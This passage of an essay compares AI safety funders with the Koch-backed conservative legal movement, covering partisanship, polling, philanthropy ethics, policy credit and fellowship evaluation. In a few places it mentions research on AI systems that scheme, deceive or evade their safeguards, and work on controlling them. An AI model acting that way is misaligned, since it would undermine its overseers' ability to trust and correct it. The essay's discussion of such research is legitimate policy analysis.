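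Todd's report was therefore right in substance, although he names only one think tank and his claim of "many" is hard to check. In October 2025 Good Ventures softened its policy and became willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI, case by case.

Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2025, when Leicht wrote that senior officials were watching where AI safety money went and readily dismissed advice they could connect to the main funders. A think tank with well-known conservative donors would have been harder to dismiss. The conservative legal movement never had this problem under Ronald Reagan, because his officials shared its politics and hired its members.

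Some people in the field now think the fear of partisanship is overdone. The blogger garrison (2026) argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that a partisan supporter does little harm to an already popular cause. For example, when Senator Bernie Sanders opposed the company Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing users shared his post and agreed with him, while adding that they disliked him. For the same reason, garrison favours funding right-wing groups concerned about AI as well.

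The camera example shows that voters can accept an idea from a politician they dislike, but senators have other worries, such as a primary challenger calling them disloyal for working with Sanders. AI Impacts points out that environmentalism won fewer policies once it became partisan. Partisan allies may be enough to make AI a prominent issue, but a federal law will probably need Republican votes and a Republican president's signature.

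### What voters want

The Koch network won some of its largest victories without much public support. In a December 2017 Gallup poll, taken just before Congress passed the tax cuts the network had promoted, 29% of Americans approved of the plan and 56% disapproved. Most people had no opinion on *Chevron*, the rule that made judges defer to federal agencies. On these issues, the donors mainly needed Republican politicians and judges to agree with them.

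AI safety donors are in almost the opposite position. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of adults worried more about the government doing too little to regulate AI than about it going too far. By September 2026, a Politico poll found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Hashim and Irwin write that voters that autumn wanted AI regulation.

These polls are not strictly comparable. Gallup asked about a particular tax plan that would cost some people money and save money for others. It is easier to approve of AI regulation in general, before anyone has said what the rules are or who will pay for them.

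Leicht argues that public support for regulation may also produce rules that do little about the dangers the donors care about most. For example, a legislator could respond to voters' anger by restricting data centres without changing how advanced models are tested. Leicht adds that AI safety has no visible measure of progress. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can see the chance of an AI catastrophe fall from 10% to 8%.

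He also thinks donors can spoil public support by trying to organise it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In his view, opposition to the ban persuaded senators partly because it looked genuine, and they might have ignored it if it had come from a campaign with a known sponsor. Americans for Prosperity drew similar suspicion, but Koch's donors could still rely on politicians who agreed with them.

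### Philanthropy for causes without a majority

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, defends donors who pursue unpopular aims. He told Ben Smith that philanthropy is well suited to "non-majoritarian" causes, meaning those with a strong ethical argument but neither a majority of voters nor a market behind them. He made the argument more fully in July 2026, in a debate with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich that appears in *What should we do about all this AI money?* in Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient Giving helps to fund.

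Berger's main example is a malaria vaccine. The children who need it can't vote in American elections, so Congress has little reason to pay for the research, and their parents have too little money to interest drug companies. He also cites housing, where people who would move to a city if it had more homes can't vote for its council, while residents who oppose construction can. The argument extends to AI safety, because people not yet born can't vote, and a company that pays for safety research can't keep all the benefits.

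Reich replied that large-scale philanthropy turns private wealth into public influence and therefore deserves scrutiny, like any other power in a democracy. He imagined Bill Gates exercising in front of a documentary about a school curriculum in Australia or New Zealand, liking it, and launching a pilot in the United States. Reich said he also has ideas about schools while he exercises, but not the money to try them out. Other taxpayers also help pay for Gates's experiment, because the government gives up revenue when it subsidises charitable giving.

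The writer Anand Giridharadas, quoted in *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy*, has a more basic objection. He argues that when people help each other through democratic institutions, they act as equals and on behalf of everyone. A foundation may do just as much good, but the people it helps have no vote on what it does.

Berger thought Reich's standard left too little room for individual freedom. He saw a billionaire's giving as broadly similar to a small donor's, since both donors are trying to act on their own idea of the good, and he didn't think anyone needed public approval for that. Some effective altruists go further and argue that undemocratic methods are acceptable when they prevent very damaging mistakes.

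Both replies apply equally well to Charles Koch. He too was acting on his idea of a good society, and his guests at Aspen discussed whether America was on the road to serfdom, which would be a serious mistake. Someone who accepts Berger's argument can still think Koch's policies were harmful, but can't object that nobody elected him to promote them.

Reich thinks donors can usefully pay for long experiments that governments and markets would not attempt, and then ask a legislature to adopt the ones that work. He sees more danger the closer donors get to changing policy themselves, and he counts partisan spending as political giving, separate from philanthropy. By this standard, a safety test that a government chooses to adopt is easy to defend, whichever donor paid for it. A lawsuit such as *Loper Bright* is harder to defend because judges with life tenure made the change without a vote in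 Congress, although supporters of the ruling say it returned power to Congress.

Berger's defence fitted AI safety well in 2016, when few voters had heard of the cause, but it fits less well now that most Americans share the concern. It still applies to specialised work that the public doesn't ask for, such as research on controlling AI systems that try to evade their safeguards. On the larger policies, donors can now claim to be helping a majority get what it wants, but they then have to show that the work they fund matches what the majority has in mind.

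### Whether AI safety has had its Horowitz Report

In 1980, the conservative legal movement's donors paid Michael Horowitz to explain why most of their law firms were failing, and the movement improved afterward. AI safety has many outside critics, but few people have written a comparable assessment for its funders. Leicht, a policy writer who shares many of the field's concerns, has come closest to doing so.

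In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups and that most of them think alike about tactics. His main evidence is their response to the Great American AI Act, a nearly 300-page draft from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. In his summary, the draft would have turned the strongest state laws on advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

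The leading safety groups rejected this draft outright, although someone who cared only about catastrophic risks might have wanted to bargain over it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group with ties to the Public First super PACs, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked pre-emption (the overriding of state laws) to murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. According to Leicht, the campaign did not discuss the draft's safety provisions.

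Leicht attributes the response to two bets. The groups expected public pressure to bring a better law later, and they had joined a broad alliance against pre-emption with unions, child safety campaigners and populists, who would never trade state laws for rules about catastrophic risks alone. He finds each bet reasonable but objects that almost everyone made the same ones, so a legislator who wants to try a different bargain can find no safety group to support her and may face advertisements against her. He wants separate organisations to make the case to conservative hawks, moderates who like technology and left-wing populists.

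He fairly presents the opposing argument that donors should concentrate on one alliance and one strategy, because Democrats will write most technology regulation and no Democrat can win a majority against unions and child safety groups. He answers that once a group can get its message to politicians, more money for the same fight achieves little. He also admits that he liked the Trahan-Obernolte draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. The November elections have since strengthened his opponents' case, because a Democratic Congress may give a better law to the groups that waited.

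Other critics are more concerned about how the field does its research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who train on programmes paid for by the same few funders, publish on their own forums and share offices, friends and partners with people at AI companies. It cites a paper by researchers who compared work on scheming, in which AI systems pursue hidden aims, with the ape language studies of fifty years ago. They worried that scientists who expect to find dangerous behaviour will over-interpret what they see, much as the earlier researchers did with their apes.

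Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal workings, was misguided. He blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers associated with them. Horowitz had similarly complained that business donors shaped the conservative firms' work.

People in the field have good answers to some of these criticisms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Academic peer review also has serious problems, including overworked reviewers who hand the job to chatbots. The field is also drawing in more people, and applications to the MATS training programme have grown about twentyfold in three years. But the need for speed is a weaker reason to ignore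 critics after publication than to publish early.

Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the largest AI safety donor is in a sense paying for criticism of its own field, as the Sarah Scaife Foundation did in 1980. Horowitz examined the law firms that donors were funding and told the donors what was wrong with them, and the foundations then withdrew money from many of the firms. Leicht, by contrast, expressly declines to make funding recommendations. None of these critics of the AI safety field is known to have caused a shift in grants on that scale.

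### Who can claim the policy results

A network deserves credit for a policy only to the extent that it made the policy more likely:

$$C = p_1 - p_0$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance of the policy result with the network's work and $p_0$ is the chance without it. If a bill had a 90% chance of failing anyway and the network raised that to 95%, the network deserves credit for 5 percentage points, however hard its staff worked. Nobody can observe $p_0$, so any estimate has to depend on who else wanted the same result.

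California's SB 1047 is the most direct example of the network's influence. The network helped write the bill, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode were among its sponsors. It passed both houses of the legislature in August 2024. Todd reports that Open Philanthropy was not funding that work by the end of the year and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had granted the political arm $1.6 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after AI companies and prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi opposed it. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

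Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, revised SB 53 along those lines, and Newsom signed it that September. Without the fight over SB 1047 there might have been no expert group and no second bill, so the network has a strong claim to putting the subject on the agenda, but a weaker claim to SB 53's contents, which reflect what the governor and the companies would accept.

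New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes got it through the legislature in June 2025, with support from safety groups. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The network probably deserves less of the credit here, because Bores had a background in computer science and his own interest in the subject, and California had already shown that a large state could pass such a law.

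The defeat of the 2025 ban on state AI laws was a larger victory, but many other people helped win it. Leicht credits public feeling, channelled by the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and says that the protest group PauseAI contributed far less. State officials of both parties also wanted to keep their powers. The ban might well have failed even without AI safety donors, although their groups helped organise the opposition.

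Many groups outside the AI safety network have also kept opposing federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025. The Trahan-Obernolte draft would override state laws for three years, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the states' differing laws to survive the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. So far the network and its allies have been better at stopping federal laws than at passing them. Similarly, the early conservative law firms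 were better at slowing regulators than at changing legal doctrine.

The donors have a better case for having influenced the AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. Coefficient Giving paid for Cybench, a set of tests of AI systems' hacking skills, and supported LAB-Bench, which covers biology. Testers now use both on models before release. Coefficient Giving also funded Redwood Research's early work on controlling AI systems, which the British institute has taken up. Paul Christiano, who founded a safety nonprofit that has received money from Open Philanthropy, became head of safety at the American institute.

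These examples show influence on how the institutes work, but their creation in 2023 had other obvious causes. ChatGPT had alarmed governments the year before, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted his country to lead on the subject. The institutes also remain fragile. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name in 2025, and Berger told Ben Smith that the institutes have struggled to keep staff.

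In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. CSET had published detailed studies of the chip supply chain, and Jason Matheny, its first director, worked in the White House while officials were developing the policy. The studies may well have helped officials see where controls would work. But the government already wanted to hold back a military rival, and the first Trump administration had restricted chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly because it thought officials cared too much about technological superiority, but the controls served that aim. Trump partly reversed even this policy in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to China.

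Muehlhauser attributes progress to years of quiet work, but he offers the chip controls, the European code of practice, the institutes and AI companies' safety policies only as arguable examples. His claim is plausible for the institutes' tests and the details of the chip controls, which needed specialists. It does not fit the defeat of the ban on state laws, where loud public opposition seems to have mattered most.

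### Measuring what the fellowships do

No study appears to have measured the effect of AI fellowships on policy the way Ash and colleagues measured the effect of Henry Manne's courses on judges' rulings. The available figures, from programmes such as Horizon and MATS, show only how many alumni found jobs in policy or AI safety. Fellows are talented and already interested in the subject, so many would have found similar jobs anyway.

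A study could follow congressional offices over time and check whether their members introduced more AI bills, or talked about AI differently, after a fellow arrived. But a rise in AI bills might only show that a member already planned to work on AI and wanted a fellow for that reason. The study of judges largely avoided this problem because courts assign most cases at random.

The numbers are also small. Suppose 20 offices take a fellow and 20 similar offices do not, and that 40% of the first group introduce an AI bill, compared with 30% of the second. The standard error of the difference is

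$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{20} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{20}} = 0.15$$

or 15 percentage points, so researchers could not distinguish the 10-point gap from chance. Ash and colleagues had far more decisions to work with, and even so their estimate for regulatory cases was imprecise.

Researchers could learn more by comparing fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place, and following both groups for about ten years. Horizon presumably knows who its finalists were. The comparison would show how the programme affected careers, including how many fellows entered government because of it, but it would be a weaker measure of the programme's effect on laws.
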